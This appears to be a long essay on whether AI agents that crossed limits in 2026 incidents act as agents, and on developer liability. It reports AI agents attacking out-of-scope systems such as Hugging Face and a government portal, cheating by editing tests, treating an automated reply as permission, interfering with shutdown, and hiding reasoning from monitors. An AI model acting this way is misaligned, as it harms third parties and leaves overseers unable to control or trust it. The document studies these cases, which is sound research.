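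Role play as a hacker can't explain the behavior of agents that nobody told to act as hackers. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw and booked him into classes months further ahead than the system normally allowed. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that users could cancel each other's bookings, and removed a stranger. Axios attributes this persistence to a "programmed instinct" but doesn't report the assistant's reasoning, so the case doesn't show that the assistant knew it was crossing a limit.

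If the role causes real acts, it may not matter much whether we call it a role or a motive. Shanahan and colleagues themselves say that the distinction begins to look "a little moot" when role play affects the world. They point out that a person who has sent real money to a swindler gets little consolation from learning that the swindler was an AI playing a part.

An agent playing a role can do real harm, but so can a computer worm, so harm alone doesn't show agency. Agency depends on whether the role works as a motive does. An actor playing a thief will normally stop if he notices that he has taken a stranger's wallet, because his real aim is to perform the play. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't stop when they recognised that the attack wasn't part of their task. They kept looking for ways around obstacles, just as a system with the motive would. Dispositionalists, who identify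 desires with tendencies to act, have little basis for distinguishing such a role from a motive, though people who think that desires require feelings will still see a difference.

The mistaken beliefs in the British tests make role play a more plausible explanation there. Mythos 5 treated a real maintainer as a character in an exercise, so it seemed not to realize that its actions could affect a real person. But it carried on when researchers corrected its notes, which is harder to explain as innocent role play.

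In a footnote to *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan later described the role-play idea more narrowly, as letting us use anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity". Understood this way, the idea is largely advice on how to talk about these systems. We may say that an agent believed or decided something, provided we remember that we are describing the character. But if the character's beliefs and goals explain which server the agent entered, they already provide the kind of explanation that the agency reading requires.

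### Conduct guided by a false belief

The strongest evidence that beliefs guided the agents is that they acted on a false one. They believed the scorer checked transcripts. No such check existed, so their belief in it, rather than the check itself, explains why agents that could already produce the right flag searched Hugging Face instead of submitting it. The belief also explains why agents warned newcomers not to look at their own flags, in case the scorer disqualified them too.

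Beliefs also seem to have affected the agents' plans in smaller ways. Wijk and colleagues report that a leading coordinator hoped Hugging Face might host the programs that the agents were supposed to attack. It sent other agents to look for a connection, and when they found none, it appeared to lose interest in the attack. But its run ended soon afterwards, so it may have just used up its budget. Another agent noticed the interval between two waves of computer restarts, predicted when the next wave would come, and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no wave came at that time.

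One agent prepared a way to interfere with the scorer. It estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases and that the risk of ruining its run might exceed 20%. It also expected a strict scorer to reject the trick. A few minutes before submitting, the agent removed what it had prepared.

Someone who thinks agents only extend what their developers set up can object that the agents' belief in a strict scorer came from text in their instructions and in the paper about the test. On this view, that text explains what the agents did without any mention of beliefs.

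But people get false beliefs from text too. A woman misreads a timetable and runs for a train that doesn't exist. The timetable explains her belief, but explaining why she runs also requires that belief and her wish to travel. The paper about the test contained no instruction to search Hugging Face. To get from the paper to the search, an agent had to combine its belief about the scorer with the goal of passing and a guess about where to find information.

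This is good evidence that the agents' behaviour can be explained by what they represented and pursued. It is weaker evidence that they weighed a moral or legal limit, because they treated the scorer as an obstacle to get around. They were most affected by the limit they thought someone was checking. It also doesn't show that everything the agents wrote was sincere. What Mythos 5 wrote about living in a simulation did little to explain its conduct, so each belief attributed to an agent needs its own evidence.

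### Refusals and vetoes

An agent's remarks about limits sometimes affect what it does. A few agents that raised a concern held back because of it, including the one that refused to join the attack and the one that dropped its plan to email a dataset's owner after 38148C vetoed it.

The case in which the agent obeyed a veto is more useful. The agent that asked for consent already had the email credentials, so no control prevented it from emailing the owner. After 38148C objected that the email would be unwanted contact and social engineering, the agent gave up this method, which might have worked, and repeated in its reasoning that it should not email the owner. 38148C had reached this judgment itself, since no instruction it had received mentioned such an email.

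Developers train models to avoid requests that look like social engineering, so a trained reaction to the phrase could have produced the same veto. Such a reaction would also explain why 38148C objected to a polite email but had itself found and posted stolen credentials, although people draw inconsistent lines too. The agents were nearly all copies of one model whose output is partly random, so a single refusal might not happen again. When Anthropic replayed its own research model's decision to leave a real company alone, the model usually didn't repeat it.

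The examples may also be too flattering, because the AI agents that selected them for Wijk and colleagues were not impartial. This kind of restraint was rare in any case.

Even so, the refusals show that a limit could change what some runs of this system did. Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4.7 support the same point about a different model, since an explicit prohibition stopped its attack. The sneeze at the funeral is a poor comparison because an agent's recognition of a limit could sometimes stop it, whereas knowing he should be quiet couldn't have stopped the man from sneezing. The premise about weighing is therefore plausible for the agents that went ahead, though how much the weighing contributed to the result in any one transcript is uncertain.

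### Whether the act was the agent's own

The lack of a request is weak evidence that an act was the agent's own. Employees still act when they follow instructions, and a computer worm can enter a particular machine without anyone requesting it.

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but some joined because other agents had assigned them the work. If acting on a request made an act someone else's, the attack would belong to the agents that joined unasked but not to those that did the same things on assignment.

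An act is an agent's own, in a modest sense, if the agent's representations and goals explain it. The evidence supports the view that many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted on their own in this sense. But crossing a known limit doesn't show that they had ultimate goals of their own, because an agent can knowingly break a rule to complete a task that someone else set.

### Agents that understand a limit and stay inside it

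Suppose the research assistant from the earlier examples reaches a login page while looking for Norway's population figures. It works out that it could probably get past the login, notes that the page's owner doesn't want visitors to do so, and finds the figures elsewhere. It shows as much agency as an assistant that breaks in, because it recognised that one of its options would cross a limit and chose another for that reason.

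If agency required crossing limits, an agent would lose it by obeying them. A bank clerk who knows the vault code and leaves the money alone would be less of an agent than a colleague who steals it. MEG, the measure of goal-directedness, would give both the same score.

Crossing a limit is easier to observe than choosing to respect one. An assistant that stops at a login page may be respecting the owner's wishes, but it may also lack the skill to continue or never have thought of doing so, and its actions would look the same. In the British tests, five of the seven models did nothing unsanctioned, but that result alone doesn't show which of them considered it and held back. An agent that gets past a control must have had the skill to do so, and if its reasoning identified the control as a limit, it also knew the limit was there.

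Seizing access therefore shows agency but is not what agency consists of. An agent can show agency just as clearly by stating what its access was for and using it for something else.

Incident reports are one-sided because investigators collect the runs in which something went wrong. The clearest evidence from obedient agents would come from cases where obeying put them at a disadvantage. Wijk and colleagues found a small example on the message board. An agent noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and that the queue was probably overwhelmed, but decided to keep to the hold anyway.

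## Experiments that could tell the two readings apart

An incident report rarely shows what an agent would have done with clearer instructions or an easier task. Researchers can find out by changing one of these conditions, running the agent many times and counting how often it crosses a limit. Anthropic and AISI did this with recordings of their own incidents. Other experiments use new tasks, and several test whether agents lacked a clear rule or broke one they had.

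### What each explanation predicts

Agents may cross limits because they are filling gaps in their instructions. An agent told to find a flag, but not where it may look, has to guess and sometimes guesses wrong. If this explanation is right, agents should almost never cross a limit that someone has stated clearly, even when the task is impossible.

Training may instead have made agents inclined to finish their tasks by any means. If so, stating the limit more clearly would make little difference. Agents should also cross the limit more often when no permitted method works, since an agent that can succeed within the limit has no need to cross it.

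If the agents are playing a role, such as a hacker's, crossings should be common when the prompt describes a contest between attackers and defenders, and rare when it presents the same goal and computers as routine office work.

| Change to the experiment | If agents fill gaps | If agents are disposed to finish at any cost | If agents play a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the limit clearly | Crossings nearly vanish | Crossings persist | Crossings fall only if the character would obey |
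| Make the task impossible by permitted methods | Little change once the limit is clear | Crossings rise | Little change |
| Give the agent a way to stop and report a problem | Crossings fall if agents hadn't known what to do when stuck | Crossings persist | Little change |
| Describe the same task as office work | Little change | Little change | Crossings fall sharply |

Gap-filling fits the extension reading best, because the people who wrote the instructions left the gap. Role play also fits it, at least where developers chose the role. A disposition to finish tasks could support either reading, since it comes from training but may also be what the agent acts on.

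Suppose an agent attacks a computer outside its task in 30% of runs, and researchers add a sentence that names the permitted computers and rules out all others. If the rate falls to 2%, most of the attacks depended on the missing sentence, which supports gap-filling. The remaining 2% would still need another explanation. If the rate falls only to 25%, most of the attacks had some other cause. That result would fit either a disposition to finish or a character who ignores rules, so the researchers would also have to vary the difficulty and the framing.

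The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference the researchers want to detect. With 50 runs in each condition, 30% is 15 attacks and 2% is one, a difference that would hardly ever arise by chance. But 25% is only two or three attacks fewer than 30%, and two batches of 50 runs under identical conditions often differ by that much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 30% to 25%, by the usual statistical standard, the researchers would need about 1,250 runs in each condition.

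### Coding tasks that only cheating can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and changed the automated tests that check each solution so that they contradicted the written description. In one task, the correct program returns 2 for a certain input, but a program passes the altered test only if it returns 3. Any program that passes must therefore have departed from the description, so cheating is easy to count without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

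The experiment used 103 short tasks, each asking for a single function, and 349 longer ones that involved repairing real software. Each task came in two versions, one with a single wrong answer in the tests and one with tests that contradicted each other. The eight models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and the open model Qwen3-Coder.

On the short tasks with contradictory tests, how often agents cheated depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The loosest prompt told agents to follow the description and pass all the tests, which they could not do honestly. The strictest told them to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, and not to shape their code just to pass. GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of the tasks under looser wording and on 1% under the strictest. The rate for o3 fell from over 85% to 33%.

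On the longer tasks, a similar change in wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. In the other setting, GPT-5 had gone from nearly always cheating to almost never cheating. Gap-filling explains that large drop but not the cheating that continued on the longer tasks, because the strict prompt had told the agents what to do about a faulty test.

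One possible reason is that the longer tasks gave agents tools and up to 50 turns, while the short ones gave them no tools and at most 10. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on the longer tasks when the harness was more elaborate, and suspect this is because developers mostly train models in harnesses with tools. Instructions may also lose influence as a run goes on, as reminders did with Mythos 5, but the experiment didn't test length separately.

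Even the loosest prompt included an instruction, in capital letters, not to modify the tests. On the longer contradictory tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder still cheated mostly by modifying the tests. The agents had been given write access to the test files, but they used it for a purpose it wasn't meant for. A missing instruction can't explain this, and no one had asked the agents to play a hacker.

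The strict prompt told agents to stop when they found a faulty test, but the harness kept returning failed solutions for another attempt. When the researchers added a way to report the fault and end the run, GPT-5's rate on the longer tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

The OpenAI models usually gave up once they had a recognised way to do so, so "at any cost" overstates their behaviour. Some of their cheating came from a setup that gave them no way to give up, which supports the extension reading. But the setup didn't force them to cheat, because an agent could have kept submitting an honest program and failed.

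*ImpossibleBench* offers only limited evidence on whether impossibility itself increases cheating, because agents can also cheat on the original tasks and the pass rate doesn't separate honest passes from dishonest ones. Letting agents try again after a failure raised the average cheating rate on the longer tasks from 33% to 38%, a small change in the direction we would expect if agents were disposed to finish tasks. However, agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on the impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that cheating on a hard task may also require understanding a lot of code.

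These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also cheat. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

### Unclear instructions and shutdown

In 2025, researchers disagreed about a similar question. Schlatter and colleagues had models answer a series of questions and told them partway through that asking for the next question would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later questions. Some leading models interfered with the shutdown, and the researchers found this hard to eliminate. Other researchers found that the interference disappeared when the instructions clearly gave the shutdown priority, and concluded that the models had been trying to reconcile conflicting orders.

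*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether the experiment provides strong evidence about situations where the shutdown request and the reasons for it are both clear. A model that has to finish a set of questions, and is then told without explanation that it is about to be shut down, might treat the shutdown as another technical obstacle. An experiment meant to show resistance has to rule out this explanation.

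Researchers who look for bad behaviour will often find some, and their examples don't show how common it is. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* mentions this criticism of earlier work. It introduces *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, which varied 12 features of the agents' situation and estimated how much each affected unsanctioned behaviour. The largest effects came from the goal in the instructions, conflicts between goals, telling the model not to act in ways humans would disapprove of, and telling it whether to act independently.

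No single explanation predicts all of these effects. Expressing disapproval fills a gap, so its influence fits the gap explanation. The effects of goals and conflicts fit a system that pursues something and runs into obstacles. Developers choose whether to tell a model to act independently, which supports the extension reading, but the instruction doesn't specify which unsanctioned act the model will choose.

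### A simulated attack that nobody requested

In September 2026, AISI published a test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. AISI ran the test in a simulation with no live systems and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model started with a summary of earlier failed attempts.

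AISI counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people use. No one had asked for such an attack, and the targets were out of scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

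Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. Astra is the more capable hacker, so it would have completed more attacks than Sol even if both had attempted them equally often. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than the other two, so skill may not explain the whole difference.

The result of zero attacks for GPT-5.5 is less informative. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI used a smaller set of tests for that model. If a model attacked as often as Sol did, a set of 20 runs would contain no attacks about 27% of the time.

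AISI then gave Astra new instructions that explicitly limited it to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. If "occasionally" means well below 29.2%, unclear instructions explain many of the original attacks but not the ones that remained. In some runs, Astra also recognised that an action was out of scope but went ahead, reasoning that it was harmless or that nothing explicitly forbade it. Astra had already recognised that its instructions didn't allow the action, even though the second reason sounds like gap-filling.

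Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

An agent playing a reckless hacker would have little reason to ask for permission. The request suggests that Astra had noticed its permission was incomplete and recognised who might be able to extend it. It then accepted an answer that didn't extend it. AISI could learn more by running the same scenario again and replying "no". If the attacks stopped, the request was a real question and the answer guided Astra's actions. If they continued at the same rate, asking made no difference to its plans.

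### OpenAI's tests of scope

OpenAI's results rank the two models the other way round. After the Hugging Face incident, the company used ExploitGym to build a honeypot test, which leaves a forbidden option within reach and records whether an agent takes it, to measure whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its scope. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol exceeded its scope 48.2% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and Astra 0.0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol.

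Both sets of results can be correct because they come from different situations. OpenAI designed its honeypot around a failure it had just studied, and it had also changed how it trained Astra. Learning to stop in one kind of exercise may not carry over to another, especially one that begins with a record of failure. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to explain how the honeypot relates to training, and warned that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

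The contrast is evidence against a simple disposition to finish tasks by any means. An agent with that disposition would also have crossed limits in OpenAI's test, because the honeypot was meant for tasks that are hard or impossible to complete properly. The results fit better with habits that depend on the situation, and OpenAI's training may have changed some of those habits.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse in OpenAI's tests. The company had planned to release it in October but withheld it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model also failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

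Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. This improvement may be connected to the model's greater tendency to carry on without asking the user, sometimes using outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

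A disposition to finish tasks would produce both changes. Gap-filling gives no reason to expect them together, because a model that is less inclined to give up would still face the same gaps. But this evidence comes from one model, and news reports describe the results without figures. OpenAI didn't claim to know the cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it planned to look for one and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour.

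### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The AI Security Institute considers this a key problem for tests of this kind and has built a tool that simulates realistic working conditions to make detection less likely.

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the results could be off in either direction. It might behave better than usual when it suspects a test of obedience, so OpenAI's 0.0% could be too low. It might also conclude that an attack in a simulation can't hurt anyone, which would make AISI's 29.2% too high as an estimate of real conduct. AISI calls awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its results. It still thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents, including a similar attack by Mythos 5 on the live internet.

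Reading the chain of thought helps only if models write down their suspicions. OpenAI tracks what it calls verbalised metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. But the company found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. A lack of written suspicion is therefore weaker evidence that the model suspects nothing for Astra than for older models.

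Observations from ordinary use avoid this problem, but they may not be representative. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience looked at more than 18,000 transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* reports that they found nearly 700 incidents in which AI systems acted against users' intentions or took deceptive actions. People are more likely to share an exchange when something strange happens in it, so the rate in this sample, about 4%, can't be applied to conversations in general. The incidents do show that such conduct also happens outside tests.

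Switching off the safeguards is less of a problem for choosing among the explanations, because they concern what the model tends to do without safeguards. The resulting rates apply only to the model in that condition, and members of the public using Astra with its filters should see far fewer completed attacks.

Developers also evaluate their own models, often just before selling them. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* observes that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra included the flattering comparison with Sol but omitted the independent findings, which appeared in the system card. OpenAI's negative verdict on GPT-6.1 Astra is more credible in this respect, because the company lost a planned release over it. Few outsiders can repeat either test, whereas Zhong and colleagues published their tasks and code.

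### Which explanation the results favour

Gap-filling explains much of the behavior, especially in short tasks, where clearer wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating. An explicit prohibition also stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays. But gap-filling doesn't explain why agents edited tests they had been told to leave alone, or why Astra sometimes attacked after AISI had specified the scope.

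The role-play explanation has the least support, though it has also had the fewest direct tests. The coding agents crossed limits without being given a hacker's role, and correcting Mythos 5's belief that it was dealing with invented characters didn't stop its attack. Every run in AISI's simulation was a cybersecurity exercise, so the results can't show what Astra would have done in another role. A better experiment would give all the agents the same computers and goal, describe the job as hacking to half and as maintenance to the rest, and state the limit clearly to half of each group.

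The results favour the view that training gives models a disposition to complete tasks. This disposition is stronger in some models and settings than in others, and a clear limit or a way to stop can often restrain it. It explains why models sometimes cross limits despite clear instructions, and why models given the same instructions behave so differently. The evidence that impossible tasks strengthen the disposition is weaker, because few experiments compare tasks that differ only in whether an honest solution exists.

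A trained disposition can also be the agent's own, as long as it interacts with the agent's representation of its situation. *ImpossibleBench* provides some evidence of this, since GPT-5 usually stopped cheating when told it could report the fault instead.

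## Whether calling it agency moves responsibility away from the developer

When a company announces that its agent "went rogue", it can sound as if the company had no part in what its own software did. Higgins objects to talk of rogue agents for this reason. But a company can also excuse itself by calling an incident "only a misconfiguration". That suggests closing a connection will solve the problem, when the model may still be disposed to attack other people's computers the next time a connection is open. Anthropic at first treated its own incidents mainly as an operational failure, and found its models' biased reasoning only when it investigated further.

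OpenAI has described the Australian breach both as something its models did and as an accidental use of them. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "our models took actions we did not intend". Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that agents "can be used in an accidental way, which is what happened here", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Although Kwon's wording implies that someone was using the agents, he still apologised on the company's behalf.

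### Agency as a social status

In *Agents without Agency*, a paper for a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society, Timaite and Castelle argue that something becomes an agent when others treat it as one, above all by holding it accountable. On this view, agency is not a property a system has by itself, so whether a system counts as an agent can vary with the observer and the legal setting.

Under a two-part definition from linguistic anthropology, an agent needs flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling its behaviour, composing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent, and that it can have rights and duties to act in certain ways and to give reasons for what it does.

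Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s with this standard. All six include control and composition, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any element of accountability. In his account, an agent that benefits from another's help may owe a favour in return.

Timaite and Castelle compare walking, driving, and sitting behind the wheel of a self-driving car to show that flexibility and accountability can be spread across people and machines. After an accident with the self-driving car, people will argue about whether the person behind the wheel or the company that designed the car is accountable, and examining the car's software won't settle the argument.

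Current AI agents do badly by this standard. Blaming one achieves little, because the model doesn't keep learning from its experience. Its explanations may have little to do with what produced its output, and few people would expect it to return a gift. Timaite and Castelle think developers nevertheless gain when the public regards their models as agents, because blame can then fall on an opaque neural network instead of the company. They warn that giving AI agents legal personhood could lead to "agency washing", in which corporations avoid liability for their products. They don't expect lawmakers to grant personhood soon, and they prefer a licensing system like California's for driverless cars, under which the state has both granted and revoked permission.

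Developers have an incentive to blame harm on an agent's autonomy, but the excuse may not work very well. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite experiments suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face called the July attack autonomous but addressed his demands to OpenAI.

A more serious objection is that a status, which depends on how people regard a model, can't explain the model's behaviour. In the British tests, Mythos 5 went outside its task far more often than other models did under similar conditions, and how people regarded the models doesn't explain the difference. A note prohibiting access stopped Opus 4.7's attack without changing how anyone regarded the model. A person can also act when nobody can hold him to account, as a castaway does when he builds a shelter.

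Timaite and Castelle could reply that flexibility explains the behaviour, while accountability determines who must answer for it. That is reasonable, but they would be conceding that researchers can look at the system to study the part of agency that explains its behaviour. The dispute about the 2026 incidents is mostly about that part.

They also object to experiments on deception in which researchers give a model a goal and then find that it schemes. In their view, the researchers assume the agency they claim to discover. This is a fair criticism of some experiments, but it applies less to the Hugging Face attack, since nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or attack that company.

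The status account has a further problem. On their message board, the agents vetoed one another's plans, gave reasons, and expected one another to keep promises. If being held accountable by others makes something an agent, they had already given one another part of that status. A defender of the account would have to explain why only people's judgements count.

### Detours and frolics

An employee is plainly an agent, but her employer often has to pay for harm she causes at work, under what lawyers call vicarious liability. The victim must show that the employee did something wrong, but needn't show that the employer did. The usual justifications are that the employer directs the work, profits from it and can better afford to pay. The employee normally remains liable as well, so holding one of them responsible doesn't release the other.

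An employer is liable only for what an employee does within the scope of her employment. The best-known test for this comes from the English case *Joel v Morison* (1834). A servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian, and the master argued that the servant had gone out of his way to visit a friend. Baron Parke told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had made a detour while on the master's business, but not if he was "going on a frolic of his own". The jury found for the pedestrian.

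Modern rules differ between countries, but many still depend partly on whose purpose the employee was serving. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, excludes from the scope of employment any independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve a purpose of the employer.

An act can fall within the scope of employment even if the employer has forbidden it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus, although his company had told its drivers in writing not to. The court held that the company could still be liable because the driver was doing the company's work, however badly.

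Suppose a company hires a researcher to collect figures on public healthcare spending. A government website blocks him, and he gets around the block to finish the job. The method is forbidden, but he is still working on his employer's project, so this looks like a detour. The OpenAI agent in the Australian case did much the same thing. Mythos 5 was also working on its assigned task when it invented people to pressure a software maintainer.

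The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' skill accurately, and agents that got flags by a forbidden method would have made the results inaccurate. An employee who burgles another firm to steal the answers to a company exam is probably serving himself. But he wants a promotion, and nobody has found that the agents wanted anything beyond succeeding at the tests and helping other agents taking them.

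An employee is on a frolic only when pursuing business of their own. Van Buren was doing so when he searched the police database in exchange for a private payment. Even the agents that helped one another were still working on OpenAI's tests, so they had no such business.

The extension reading therefore strengthens the case for holding the company liable. If an agent had no goal except its assigned task, its break-in looks like a detour. To call it a frolic, the company would have to show that the agent had separate goals, not just that it chose its own methods, and there is no good evidence of such goals. Even then, a victim could argue that the company had been careless, as a firm might be if it gave its keys to an employee it knew to be a burglar.

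### Where the comparison fails

Vicarious liability makes an employer legally responsible for a wrong an employee commits. An AI agent can't commit a legal wrong, because it isn't a legal person and has no legal duties. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even if the program malfunctions unexpectedly. A court could still hold the company responsible, either by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a wrong or by treating the company as having acted through its software.

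An AI agent also has no assets of its own, so victims can't collect damages from it, and the threat of dismissal won't make it more careful. That makes it more important for someone else to pay. Timaite and Castelle cite legal scholars who consider vicarious liability still relevant to an "inherently insolvent" AI agent. According to ITWeb, under existing law the answer is always to "find the deployer". An agent that paid its own costs and copied itself could leave no operator to find, but the agents in the 2026 incidents were far from that.

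More than one organisation may count as the employer. In the British tests, Anthropic had trained Mythos 5, but AISI wrote its instructions and connected it to the internet. In Anthropic's own tests, Irregular had built the exercises. A court that decided Mythos 5 was an agent would still have to work out how to divide the damages between these organisations.

The difference matters most in criminal law, where liability commonly depends on knowledge and intent, as Live Science notes. Prosecutors who charge a company usually look for people whose state of mind they can attribute to it. With an AI agent, perhaps nobody at the company intended the break-in or knew about it in time. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024) had already listed the "state of mind" of AI agents among the questions likely to cause legal disputes.

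A dog is in some ways a better comparison for an AI agent than an employee is, because it acts but has no legal personhood, money or criminal intent. Under the traditional common-law rule, an owner who knows that her dog tends to bite is liable if it bites someone, even if she took care. She can't excuse herself by saying that the dog decided to bite. If she says only that someone left the gate open, she leaves out the dog's tendency to bite, which is why the open gate mattered.

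### A statute against blaming the AI

A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, before any of the summer's incidents, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Maggy Krell, the legislator behind the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

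The statute stops a company from using its agent's autonomy as a defence, but the victim still has to prove a claim against the company. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault belongs to others. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, people were already responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

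On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) relied on this statute when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. It argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing others to access them. LASST may have difficulty proving that OpenAI acted knowingly, because OpenAI says it discovered its agents' role only after Hugging Face had locked them out. OpenAI's staff had earlier seen agents misusing the package store, but that isn't the same as knowing about an attack on another company.

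The agency reading could make OpenAI's legal position worse. Courts often attribute what an employee learns at work to her employer, and some of the agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their authorisation. A court could treat this as knowledge and attribute it to OpenAI. That would be a large step to take with software, which the Ninth Circuit called "a tool" in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity.

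### State governments

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him rejecting "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blaming a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance.

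Yet Bonta's complaint also depends on how the models tend to behave. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he accuses OpenAI of developing "dangerous models that fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors. This is consistent with holding OpenAI responsible, because if a company knows that its models behave this way, it has more reason to expect an attack and guard against one.

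OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't help OpenAI argue that nobody could have foreseen the incident. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these self-reported incidents don't amount to 80 confirmed attacks.

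California wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 for each violation. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total only $400,000, though the court might count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter much more. When IBTimes UK reported on the case in mid-November, no court had ruled on the state's claims.

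Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that he wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. He also wants the company to stop giving ChatGPT "false human attributes", which Timaite and Castelle might also recommend. But removing a chatbot's misleading personality wouldn't necessarily make an agent less likely to break into a server.

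### The Australian inquiry

In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Associated Press, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). When Kwon testified on 6 October, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law.

At that hearing, Kwon didn't use the agent's independence as a defence. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI learned of the breach in August but waited until 10 September to email the government. Information Age reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without that email. He also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites.

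Weak protection isn't permission, though it could affect how a court divides the fault. Albanese said investigators would also look into why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

Six days after the hearing, the parliamentary committee sent the prime minister its early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wants independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also recommends that companies that want to train new models in Australia give security agencies early access to them. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

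None of these recommendations depends on whether an AI agent has agency, but they address the worry about misconfiguration better than a simple repair would. An expert inside a company could notice that a model keeps trying to get around obstacles, even if every attempt so far has failed.

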